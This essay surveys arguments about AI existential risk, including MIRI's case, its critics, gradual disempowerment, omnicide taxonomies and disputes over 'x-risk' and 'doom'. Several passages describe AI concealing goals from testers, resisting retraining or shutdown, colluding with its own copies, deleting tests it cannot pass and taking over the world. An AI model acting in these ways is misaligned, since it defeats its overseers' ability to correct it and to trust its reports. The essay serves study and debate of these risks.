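In this argument, a system has a goal if it behaves as if it wants something, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, because it protects its queen, sets traps and adapts to its opponent's moves. Bensinger and Howe argue that carrying out a long project in an unpredictable world requires the same kind of persistence. Companies want AI that can run such projects, so they will train AI to pursue goals.

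Gowers once thought this was the weak point. When he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI couldn't want to kill everyone unless it was capable of wanting things at all. He now counts his old objections among those that people think of first and that already have standard replies.

An AI's goals might be good, but the *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so even a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily work out what is right and do it. The thesis doesn't show that bad goals are likely. MIRI bases that claim on an argument about training.

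Training can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a company rewards an AI for reducing the number of customer complaints, and the AI makes the complaint form impossible to find. The company chose a bad target, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. If the company chooses a good target but the AI ends up pursuing something that only coincided with it in training, such as long conversations with customers, that is a failure of *inner alignment*. Bensinger and Howe consider inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers have no reliable way to give an AI any particular goal.

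Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but people evolved drives such as a taste for sugar and fat rather than a general desire to spread their genes. That taste once led them to nourishing food and now leads them to ice cream.

Kraus doubts that the analogy is close enough. AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can stop the process, test the results and change the method. They also need products that customers find useful and the law permits. Bensinger and Howe would answer that tests reveal only behaviour, and that an AI whose goals differ from its developers' has reason to behave well until it can get away with acting differently.

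They cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept the secret during evaluations and reasoned, rather poorly, about when to lie. This is good evidence that a model can hide a goal from its testers, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training creates hidden goals, because the researchers put this one there themselves.

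Another commenter on *The Problem* pointed out that some goals should be easier to instil than others. An AI told to gather as much power as possible would probably keep that goal, since power is useful for almost any other goal it might have. The essay seems to assume that all goals are about equally hard to instil. If that is false, some acceptable goal might also be easy to instil, though the commenter didn't name one.

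### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage." The term sets a high standard that even the US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not meet, since it did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. A government, a company or an AI can hold the advantage and may choose not to use it.

An explosion could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI software doubles in quality every six months, the leader's software is twice as good. If progress accelerates until software doubles in quality every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as good. This assumes that the rival can't buy, copy or steal the leader's discoveries, but Hanson expected rivals to do so.

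Bensinger and Howe start from what they consider the minimum advantage an AI would have over people. They imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans and never sleep. Each week would give these scientists about two hundred years of thinking. Bensinger and Howe call this two hundred years of scientific progress, which is too generous, as they later concede. Experiments take time, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter.

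Fast thinkers could still need fewer experiments. Space probe designers can't launch probes often enough to rely on trial and error, so they plan carefully and run simulations. A superintelligence might do the same before every experiment. It might also prefer to work with microbes or tiny machines, which can act and multiply much faster than anything on a human scale.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a story about an AI called Sable. It steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and eventually invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Kraus objects that each step gives people a chance to stop it, for example with better security at the laboratories. The story also requires people to be remarkably inattentive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects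 that an AI started a plague that lasts for years.

The reply is that no particular plan has to work. A superintelligence could prepare many attempts in secret and need only one to succeed, so flaws in any single scenario matter less. This reply is more convincing for an AI far beyond human ability than for one slightly better than a good human team. The weaker AI would have fewer plans, and a failed attempt would alert people.

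A different objection is that no single AI will be able to dominate. One commenter on *The Problem* expects dozens or hundreds of AI designs, organised into anywhere from dozens to billions of competing firms. The commenter thinks markets and institutions would constrain these AIs as they constrain selfish people now, such as Adam Smith's butcher, who provides dinner without caring about his customers.

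Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Many of them could be copies of a few models, and two copies of an AI that cares only about making paperclips have no reason to fight over which of them makes the paperclips. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent collusion on that scale. But if alignment failed badly enough, the argument would still work without a single dominant AI, as long as AIs as a group had a decisive advantage over people.

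Human states also keep the peace partly by threatening one another. *AI Survival Stories*, a reply by philosophers to their critics, argues that this may not protect people from AI, because deterrence requires some balance of power and humans may have no way to threaten a superintelligence.

### Reasons to remove people

An AI can be dangerous without disliking people. The chess engine Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, keeps its present goal and controls more resources.

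People may obstruct an AI that has the wrong goals by switching it off, retraining it or building a rival. They also use land, energy and materials that it could use for something else. Once the AI has a decisive advantage, people can do little to stop it, but they still use those resources. Bensinger and Howe compare humans in that position to crabgrass on a building site.

One commenter asked why an AI couldn't pursue its goal while accepting that people might change that goal. Bensinger and Howe answer that an AI with one goal will expect to achieve less of it if the goal is later replaced. That is true of an AI that cares about nothing else. The earlier dispute about goals includes whether training could also produce a lasting willingness to accept correction.

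Economists have a more surprising reason for hope, the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous. It shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can do 1,000 calculations or cook 100 meals in a day, while a person can do one calculation or cook ten meals. To cook a meal, the AI gives up ten calculations, but the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI trades the person five calculations for each meal, both gain. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses this reasoning to argue that people will still have jobs, because the computing power AI needs is scarce in a different way from human time.

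Bensinger and Howe reply that Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger party could gain more by taking what the weaker one has. If the land that feeds a person could power machines worth a hundred times as much to the AI as that person's cooking, trade won't save the person. Similarly, many horses were no longer worth feeding after the car arrived, even though they could still pull carts.

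This answers the claim that humans would survive because they were useful, but an AI with a slight regard for people might still leave them a small share of the Earth. Rationalists disagree about whether to call that outcome doom, but it could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if humans permanently lost control of their future.

### Why nobody could undo it

Extinction is clearly permanent, but it is less obvious why disempowerment would be, since no human tyranny has lasted forever. Rulers die, soldiers change sides, neighbours invade and subjects rebel. A superintelligence in control of the world would not age, could keep copies of itself and would not need human soldiers. If it had a decisive advantage over everyone, no outside power could defeat it. It would also have a reason to prevent changes to its goals, since such changes would make its present goals harder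 to achieve.

People might avoid this by keeping a reliable way to stop AI. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would track the necessary chips, restrict the work to monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI thinks such a switch would work only if people used it before a superintelligence existed. Even before then, using it becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, so people could lose much of their ability to stop AI while still nominally in charge.

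The argument also assumes that the AI waits until it can win. A less capable system might attempt a takeover too early, kill millions of people and lose. If civilisation recovered, this would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It would also give people a very clear warning of the danger.

### What speed adds

An explosion makes each of these problems harder because safety work takes time. Suppose software doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles (*r* = 2), and the first software doubling takes six months. Software then improves by about 37 percent during a three-month safety review that begins at the start. If the same review begins after four doublings, software improves nearly sixfold before the reviewers finish, and their findings may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

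Political decisions would suffer too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

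MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will speed up while people, parliaments and courts do not. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. They compare the mismatch to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

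Faster progress also leaves fewer opportunities to learn from accidents. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment may be "one-strike-and-you're-out", though they don't think it is impossible. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. They can do this with an AI that is too weak to take over, but not with one that has taken over. In rationalist writing, the *first critical try* is the first attempt to align an AI that could take over.

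In an exchange below *The Problem*, a defender of MIRI's position compared this to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn plenty while the dragon is a baby, but once it is an adult it can burn the city down. They have to apply those lessons to the adult correctly the first time, whether it grows up in a day or in ten years.

His opponent accepted that there was a first critical try but questioned whether the lessons from weak AI would fail to carry over, arguing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although the two places differ in countless ways. The defender answered with an example in which 24 things change between weak AI and AI that could take over. Careful researchers see early signs of 12 and foresee another 6, but the remaining 6 surprise them.

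The opponent asked what those changes were. One serious possibility is that an AI deliberately behaves well until it can win. But if researchers had found methods that prevented this in weaker systems, he saw no particular reason for those methods to stop working just when AI could take over. The defender replied that existing methods were already failing, since current models sometimes deleted software tests they couldn't pass.

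The disagreement is about how much people can learn beforehand, which depends partly on the explosion's speed. If the 24 changes arrive over twelve generations of AI, researchers meet about two at a time and can correct most mistakes while they are still small. In a very fast explosion, they might meet all 24 at once. MIRI's defenders think the danger would be extreme even in a gradual takeoff, partly because they don't expect companies to use the extra time well. But their case is much stronger if the takeoff is fast.

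### When the AI does what its owners want

*Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe. So even if the worry about misaligned AI turns out to be unnecessary, it would still be an open question who gets the useful work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would solve humanity's other problems. One of their main worries is a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. If AI could do all their jobs, a small group could rule without their consent. The group could also use AI to watch for conspiracies, and AI aligned with the group would never change sides.

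Bostrom listed a takeover of this kind among his "shrieks" in 2002. It would require a decisive strategic advantage and some way to make the result last. Better alignment might make such a takeover easier, because a tyrant could rely less on an AI that sometimes disobeyed.

Values can also become permanent without a coup. *Value lock-in* means that one set of values comes to govern the future with no real prospect of change. If an intelligence explosion had happened in 1750, controlled by governments that considered slavery normal, an AI that faithfully carried out their wishes might have protected slavery forever, even though most of the people in charge would not have thought of themselves as villains.

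Present values may contain equally serious mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an explosion to force decisions about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space, possibly within a few years of each other. These decisions could be hard to reverse. If people decided that digital minds had no rights, for example, an enormous economy might come to depend on their labour before anyone found out whether they could suffer.

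MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advice from an aligned superintelligence would help with some problems, but others will arrive before one exists. Agreements to share power also have to come early, while governments are still unsure who will be ahead and might be glad to sign them. A government that expects to control superintelligence next month has little reason to sign.

One proposal is to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and give many parties access to advanced AI. This would make a human takeover harder, but it could make a misaligned AI more likely if one of those parties were careless. MIRI's proposed ban could instead make a human takeover easier, because it needs tight international control over AI chips and somebody would have to exercise that control. People who mainly fear AI and people who mainly fear its owners can therefore both believe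 in existential risk and want nearly opposite policies.

### Accumulating damage

None of the remaining routes requires an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive from accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She thinks an accumulative catastrophe could still end abruptly, because smaller harms could leave economies, governments and public trust so fragile that a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

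Her example, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals can attack power grids through insecure household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs that use automated sanctions against each other.

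In the story, AI-driven cyberattacks then hit power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots begin. Governments can't restore order because few people believe what they are told, and can't cooperate with each other because each has its own emergency. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no AI has taken over or tried to.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become a global one. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. The survivors would still have books, metals and farmland, and they might rebuild over several centuries. Her scenario also needs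 something that would prevent them from rebuilding, such as a war that ruins the climate or an engineered disease that keeps returning.

She also answers critics who say nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers the complexity a strength because it is realistic, and proposes simulations and a network of agencies to look for warning signs, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. Until somebody builds those simulations, it's hard to say whether the combined danger is large or most of these harms would remain serious but separate.

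### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions collapsing. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how people might lose control while institutions seem to work very well. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

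Every step could be sensible for the person who takes it. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have. Voters choose politicians who follow AI advice because the advice is good. Economic output keeps rising, so nothing looks like a crisis. Eventually humans contribute almost nothing and have almost no means of objecting.

Some of the comments on *The Problem* explain why owning the AI and living on the profits might not protect people. Very capable AIs could take their property through lawful lobbying, manipulative advertising and contracts that nobody understands. One commenter recalled peasants who lost their land and way of life under laws they had no power to change, even though society later became richer. Another pointed out that capitalism has been good for humans but often terrible for animals, which can't defend their claim to the places where they live.

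People would have decades to notice a slow version of this process and might pass laws to stop it in time. But a country that kept humans in every important job might fall behind one that didn't, so the laws would probably have to be international. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, considers the danger highly credible even if AI never makes a sudden jump in ability.

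### Five ways to kill everyone

Gradual disempowerment can also end in extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of this kind in its classification of ways AI could lead to *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto who announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety.

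The stories are meant for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask how. They are classified by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, who.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections. They replace farms with solar panels, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries give drone fleets automatic rules for retaliation. Small border violations escalate into a world war that human leaders can't stop. |
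| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a lethal disease and tries to use its private vaccine to bargain for safety. |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity to die rehearse their attacks in simulated worlds until they have solved every problem. |
| AI | A social media AI obtains a stolen copy of a more general AI. Together they win a war with the help of human supporters, then use the surviving people as raw material. |

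Some stories could fit more than one category, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each to the first that applies. They count a killing as intentional even if the killers meant to attack only some people and the deaths spread much further. The five categories cover every possible omnicide by definition. This makes the list useful for checking whether a safety plan has overlooked something, but it doesn't show which kinds are likely.

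Only the last row resembles MIRI's argument, and even there people play a large part. Solving alignment might prevent that catastrophe without doing much about the state that programs its drones too aggressively or the terrorist whose AI obeys perfectly. Most of the stories could also happen without an intelligence explosion, although the robotics companies in the third begin by automating most of their AI research.

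Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and their subject also excludes futures in which most people survive under permanent tyranny. Their classification therefore covers only part of existential risk. The wider concept allows every combination of explosion and catastrophe:

| | Existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence explosion** | A misaligned superintelligence takes permanent control, or a small group uses an obedient one to do the same. | AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, and people keep the power to correct their mistakes. |
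| **No intelligence explosion** | AI gradually replaces people in the economy and government until they can never regain control. | AI-driven cyberattacks cause long blackouts and many deaths, but societies recover. |

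## Extinction, disempowerment and doom: what rationalists disagree about

Two people can agree on how likely each of these futures is and still give very different probabilities of x-risk. Many rationalists follow Bostrom and include any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, while others mean only extinction. "Doom" is even less precise, and people who use it often don't notice that they mean different things.

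### "X-risk" as extinction only

Andrew Critch uses "existential risk" only for extinction, although he knows that Bostrom meant more by it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers research that might help prevent human extinction and leaves out other global catastrophes. The paper justifies this focus on the grounds that extinction is relatively concrete and that nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

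Critch explained his choice of words in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He thinks that Bostrom's wider category deserves a name, but that people argue much more about which outcomes are as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. Computer scientists, he says, have little patience with vague terms but can work with the question of whether humans still exist.

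Critch suggested the term "societal scale risk" for everything else on a very large scale, such as a totalitarian regime that lasts forever or a world full of suffering AI systems. He didn't want the people trying to prevent such things to split into factions over whether each one is worse than extinction.

His definition also avoids some arguments about alignment. Suppose many people own many AI systems, and some owners quickly grow rich while others grow poor. People will disagree about whether those systems are aligned with humanity, but they don't have to settle that to ask whether AI caused human extinction. However, what counts as extinction can also be unclear. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post by a listener to the podcast, asks whether humans would be extinct if everyone had replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind.

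Gowers uses "x-risk" in the same narrow way. He had put off reading about the subject partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. A broader definition that also covers the loss of distant galaxies has little relevance to that concern.

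### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

People who worried about extinction had already lost control of the term "AI safety". In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger recalls that they adopted it around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by placing it alongside problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Others then used the term for work on self-driving cars, though Critch had often heard people insist that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety". Krueger later became a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, was willing to describe his own work as AI safety, but not with the word "existential" added.

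Yudkowsky and others responded with a deliberately clumsy name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", for the project of preventing AI from exterminating humanity. AISafety.info's online guide entry *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* calls the name facetious and explains that people kept using the alternatives to refer to smaller risks. Its example is a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

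MIRI (2023) used the new word on its website in March, with "alignment" in brackets to explain it. The word is clearly not about employment, but it leaves out the lost future that Bostrom's definition was meant to include. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a short blog post from that May, welcomed the fact that people could now talk openly about AI killing everyone, but still called it weird to mention "the stakes being higher than merely killing all humans".

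The word also misleads if its users don't expect everyone to die. One critic on LessWrong thought that a successful AI takeover might well kill a billion people but would probably leave some alive, perhaps because the AI was very slightly kind or as part of a bargain with other powerful beings. The critic drew an analogy to someone who works to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining power because they fear wars and lasting tyranny. It would be odd for them to describe their work as stopping him from killing every American.

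According to the same critic, Yudkowsky and Soares accept when pressed that AI might not kill everyone. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI stores people's minds and sells them to aliens a billion years later. The other person in this exchange agreed to check whether he had estimated extinction to be less likely than takeover.

The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov would reserve the term "notkilleveryoneism" for extinction. In *Levels of Doom*, he points out that some people don't mind permanent disempowerment and others consider it unavoidable even in a good future. A campaigner whose real worry is everyone dying weakens the case by combining it with a loss that much of the audience would accept.

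Nesov also thinks most of Yudkowsky's argument would hold even if AI spared humanity. An AI with unintended goals and a decisive strategic advantage could still take control permanently, and caring slightly about people would only change how it treated them afterwards. MIRI invites the objection that AI would probably leave survivors, though, because *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome.

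### If humans keep only the Solar System

In 2025 Nesov discussed a case on LessWrong that separates the usages. In it, superintelligent AIs take almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies that can be reached from Earth, but they aren't cruel and they leave humans the Solar System. Nesov expects that people in such a world could live without ageing, move their minds into computers and make themselves much more intelligent, within the limits of one star's resources.

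Many people would be delighted with this outcome, but Nesov counts it as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense because humanity has permanently lost nearly everything it might have had. If each galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, humans keep one star out of 4 × 10²⁰. In a good future, by his standard, people who want to can grow into far more capable beings, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A civilisation confined to one star while AIs own everything else would not meet that standard, because its relevance would be permanently limited.

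The main objection is that people compare possible futures with the present. Nobody owns those galaxies today, so failing to get them seems nothing like being killed. Nesov replied that humanity is the only known intelligent life that could settle them, and that it has no good reason to give them up. Others doubted that humans would ever go, because debris in orbit might make launches impossible or travel between galaxies might not be worthwhile. Few would call people doomed if they stayed at home for one of those reasons and flourished.

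Another objection concerns what the AIs do with the other galaxies. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. One commenter argued that an AI willing to leave humans a star must have values at least partly like ours, and so would probably do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. The commenter also guessed that most people who accept the Solar System outcome would change their minds if the AIs turned everything else into paperclips.

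That guess seems right, but the argument about values is weaker than it looks, because an AI might have to give up very little to spare humanity. According to an estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, an AI could keep the Earth from overheating by delaying its expansion by about a month, which would lose roughly one part in a trillion of the value available. An AI with only a very slight preference for sparing humanity might accept that loss and still use the galaxies for something worthless.

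Some commenters thought the case hardly worth discussing because they expected any AI that took over to wipe people out, as humans have wiped out many other species. Nesov answered that humans usually destroy species because preserving them is inconvenient, and mistreat farm animals because they are useful. He argued that a superintelligence would find people neither very inconvenient to preserve nor useful. He added that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on what its user thinks is likely, since people with different forecasts need it to talk to one another.

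Even one person's proposals can conflict. A commenter said he would normally count a future as an existential catastrophe only if it lost more than 99.999 percent of humanity's potential. Measured by the number of stars, the Solar System case easily meets that condition. He then suggested calling a future extremely bad if it contains no more value than a thousand times the happiest billion lives of 2024, or a trillion happy lives. Bostrom's figure for a billion people staying on Earth for a billion years was 10¹⁶ lives. If those lives were as happy, that future would contain ten thousand times as much value as the threshold, so it would not count as extremely bad. The two tests give opposite answers for a civilisation with one star because the first measures the potential humanity has lost, while the second measures the value it still has.

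### A 20 percent chance of doom and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe

Because of Nesov's case, one person can put the probability of doom at 20 percent and the probability of an existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 percent. The forecast below is an invented example of this kind. Its last three columns show which outcomes count under each usage, with "doom" in a fairly narrow sense.

| Outcome | Probability | Extinction | Doom | Existential catastrophe |
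|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and does nothing worthwhile afterwards | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI keeps some people in miserable conditions | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI leaves humans a comfortable Solar System | 75% | No | No | Yes |
| Humanity keeps most of its potential | 5% | No | No | No |
| **Total that counts** | | **10%** | **20%** | **95%** |

A listener who hears "20 percent" might easily assume that the other 80 percent means a good outcome. Nesov compares this to a motte and bailey, in which someone retreats from a bold claim to a more defensible one when challenged. Here the speaker implies that humanity's future is probably safe, then falls back on the claim that AI probably won't do anything horrific to people. Someone can also mislead in the other direction, by announcing an extremely high probability of doom and letting the audience imagine everybody dying,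 while privately putting extinction at 50 percent and counting comfortable disempowerment as the rest of the doom figure.

People can mean different things by an x-risk estimate without anyone being dishonest. In an interview, Ben Mann of Anthropic gave his x-risk probability as 0 to 10 percent. Nesov thought this would be an unusual position if Mann meant x-risk in Bostrom's sense, but quite an ordinary one if he meant extinction.

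Other readers understood the numbers differently. One took "p(doom)" to mean the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. On that reading, someone who puts doom at 20 percent and existential catastrophe at 90 percent must expect most of the danger to come from something else, such as a pandemic. Another thought that doom might include a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. Doom could then be more likely than existential catastrophe, because civilisation might recover from such a disaster. Several people complained that "P(x-risk)" makes no sense, since a risk is already a probability.

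Nesov recommends dropping the word "doom" and giving separate probabilities for extinction and permanent disempowerment. A single very low or very high estimate can be enough. If someone puts existential catastrophe at 3 percent, their estimate for extinction can't be higher than that, and if they put extinction at 95 percent, only 5 percent remains for everything else. But a 20 percent estimate for extinction is compatible with anything from 20 to 100 percent for existential catastrophe. All this assumes that human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, which people who would welcome AI successors deny.

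### Is disempowerment doom?

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum answered a small poll on the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The scale ran from a catastrophe of suffering to a world in which everyone becomes much richer but inequality grows. The outcomes in between were human extinction, an AI that keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever, and an AI that takes control without bloodshed, prevents humans from settling space and rapidly improves their lives.

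About 17 of the 21 people who answered the poll, or roughly 80 percent, did not count disempowerment as doom. A random sample of this size would leave a range from roughly 60 to 92 percent, and these were volunteers on a forum for effective altruists, possibly with a few readers from LessWrong, so the poll can't show what rationalists in general think. It does show that writers can't assume Bostrom's sense even among people likely to have read him.

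One participant put the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life at 15 percent and the chance of disempowerment without such a catastrophe at 60 percent. This person's probability of doom is therefore 15 percent if "doom" means only the catastrophe, or 75 percent if it also includes disempowerment.

Another participant objected that most of the milder AI takeovers on the scale seemed unrealistic, because people who are powerless, useless and in the way generally end up dead. The poll's author replied that the question was about what counts as doom, not what is likely. That is a fair reply, but people who have never taken an outcome seriously may not have decided whether to call it doom.

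### Has ordinary English overruled Bostrom?

Defenders of Bostrom's broader sense of "x-risk" argue that the category it covers needs a name. For a total utilitarian, permanent collapse and premature extinction are bad for the same reason: each destroys nearly all the happiness the future could have contained. English already has the word "extinction" for everyone dying, and if "x-risk" comes to mean the same thing, the wider category will have no short name. Nesov also values the term as a reminder that a company deciding next year whether to build a superintelligence may be deciding who gets the galaxies, which the usual vocabulary makes easy to forget.

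The case against using "x-risk" for the loss of future growth starts from the ordinary meaning of "existential". When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that the country could be destroyed. A politician who used the word for a war that threatened only future growth would seem to be misleading people. One commenter compared "x-risk" to "meme", which Richard Dawkins coined for a unit of cultural inheritance but most people now use for internet jokes. Few of the people who now talk about x-risk are total utilitarians, and the term's meaning has changed as its users have.

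Another commenter's explanation is that the people who first worked on x-risk gave unusually great weight to the distant future and agreed with one another, so they felt no pressure to spell out the definition. After ChatGPT made the subject popular, the commenter said, people arrived who cared mainly about the coming decades and used the same words for the dangers that worried them.

Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about "existential". She takes it as a reason to rename Bostrom's category, which would still need a definition. She also mentions that "existential" could be defended on the grounds that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. She keeps the word for continuity.

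Some effective altruists have looked for a new abbreviation for extinction risk instead. One forum user suggested "e-risk", "d-risk" (for death or disappearance) and "a-risk" (for annihilation), but noted that "e-risk" could be confusing because "existential" also starts with an e. A reader who had at first assumed that "x-risk" had always meant extinction replied with a proposal to keep it for extinction and use "ex-risk" for existential risk. Others wanted fewer acronyms, or feared that a separate one for extinction would draw attention away from existential risk as a whole. On LessWrong, someone asked whether it was too late to make "x-risk" mean that everyone dies and "doom" mean that the future is bad but people may survive.

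It is probably too late to get everyone to use "existential risk" in the same sense. Philosophers still mostly use Bostrom's sense, while a newspaper reader who sees "existential risk from AI" will think of extinction. A writer who wants both to understand can say "extinction" or "permanent disempowerment", as Nesov recommends.

### If AIs replace humans

Many people would welcome the Solar System case, though it is a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. In the opposite case, every human dies but happy AIs spread through the galaxies, as with the extremist's uploads that Torres imagined. On some readings of Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe.

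Greaves accepts that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). She adds that even replacement by AIs that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe, if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Her claim is about the value of the outcome and doesn't imply that anyone should kill humans to bring it about. But it does mean that the extinction Gowers worries about can fall outside Bostrom's category of existential risk.

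One participant in the 2025 discussion thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would, so he was worried about doom for those now living but hardly at all about x-risk. Nesov disagreed that AIs would be better in the long run, because human minds could eventually be improved just as far. He also pointed out that a later, misaligned superintelligence could push aside the first human-level AIs as well as people.

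Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, thinks this way of counting is dangerous. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) distinguishes between "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life from Earth, whether human or AI, and "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. A future in which humanity disappears and blissful AIs inherit the universe is a large hx-risk but a negligible x-risk. Hendrycks attributes the distinction to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and says it was a way to play down human extinction. But a separate word can also make the danger to humans harder to overlook, which is how Hendrycks uses it.

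Hendrycks's argument begins with total utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness equally, whatever their species. If AIs can feel, they may be able to produce far more happiness than humans from the same electricity, and they can be copied in enormous numbers. Giving them everything would then produce the most happiness in total. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gets more pleasure than anyone else from every resource, and Hendrycks thinks AI could make it real.

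He acknowledges that utilitarians usually want to leave something for humans. In a paper on digital minds, Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. Hendrycks calls the human share a terrarium. But if the same division applied to Nesov's four billion galaxies, humans would get about 400,000, far more than the Solar System. By a total utilitarian's count, leaving humans that share would give up at most one ten-thousandth of the available value.

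Hendrycks's stronger point is that nobody can arrange the future so precisely. If voters decided to limit AI's power and keep people in charge, a utilitarian at an AI company might see this as a terrible waste of future happiness and release AIs that could take control, accepting some risk of human extinction. The utilitarian could do this without wanting anyone to die. Hendrycks therefore regards utilitarian staff as an "insider threat" and suggests that the government could eventually limit their influence.

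Hendrycks cites people who at least discuss handing over control to AIs. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for giving it to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they may be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, although Hendrycks notes that he was thinking of a single human dictator rather than a democracy.

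The evidence for how common such views are is much weaker. Hendrycks cites Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 percent because they think it will simply be fitter to survive. Hendrycks links the second group to accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible and value intelligence more than happiness. These figures are one researcher's impressions, and believing that AI will be morally superior doesn't make someone a utilitarian.

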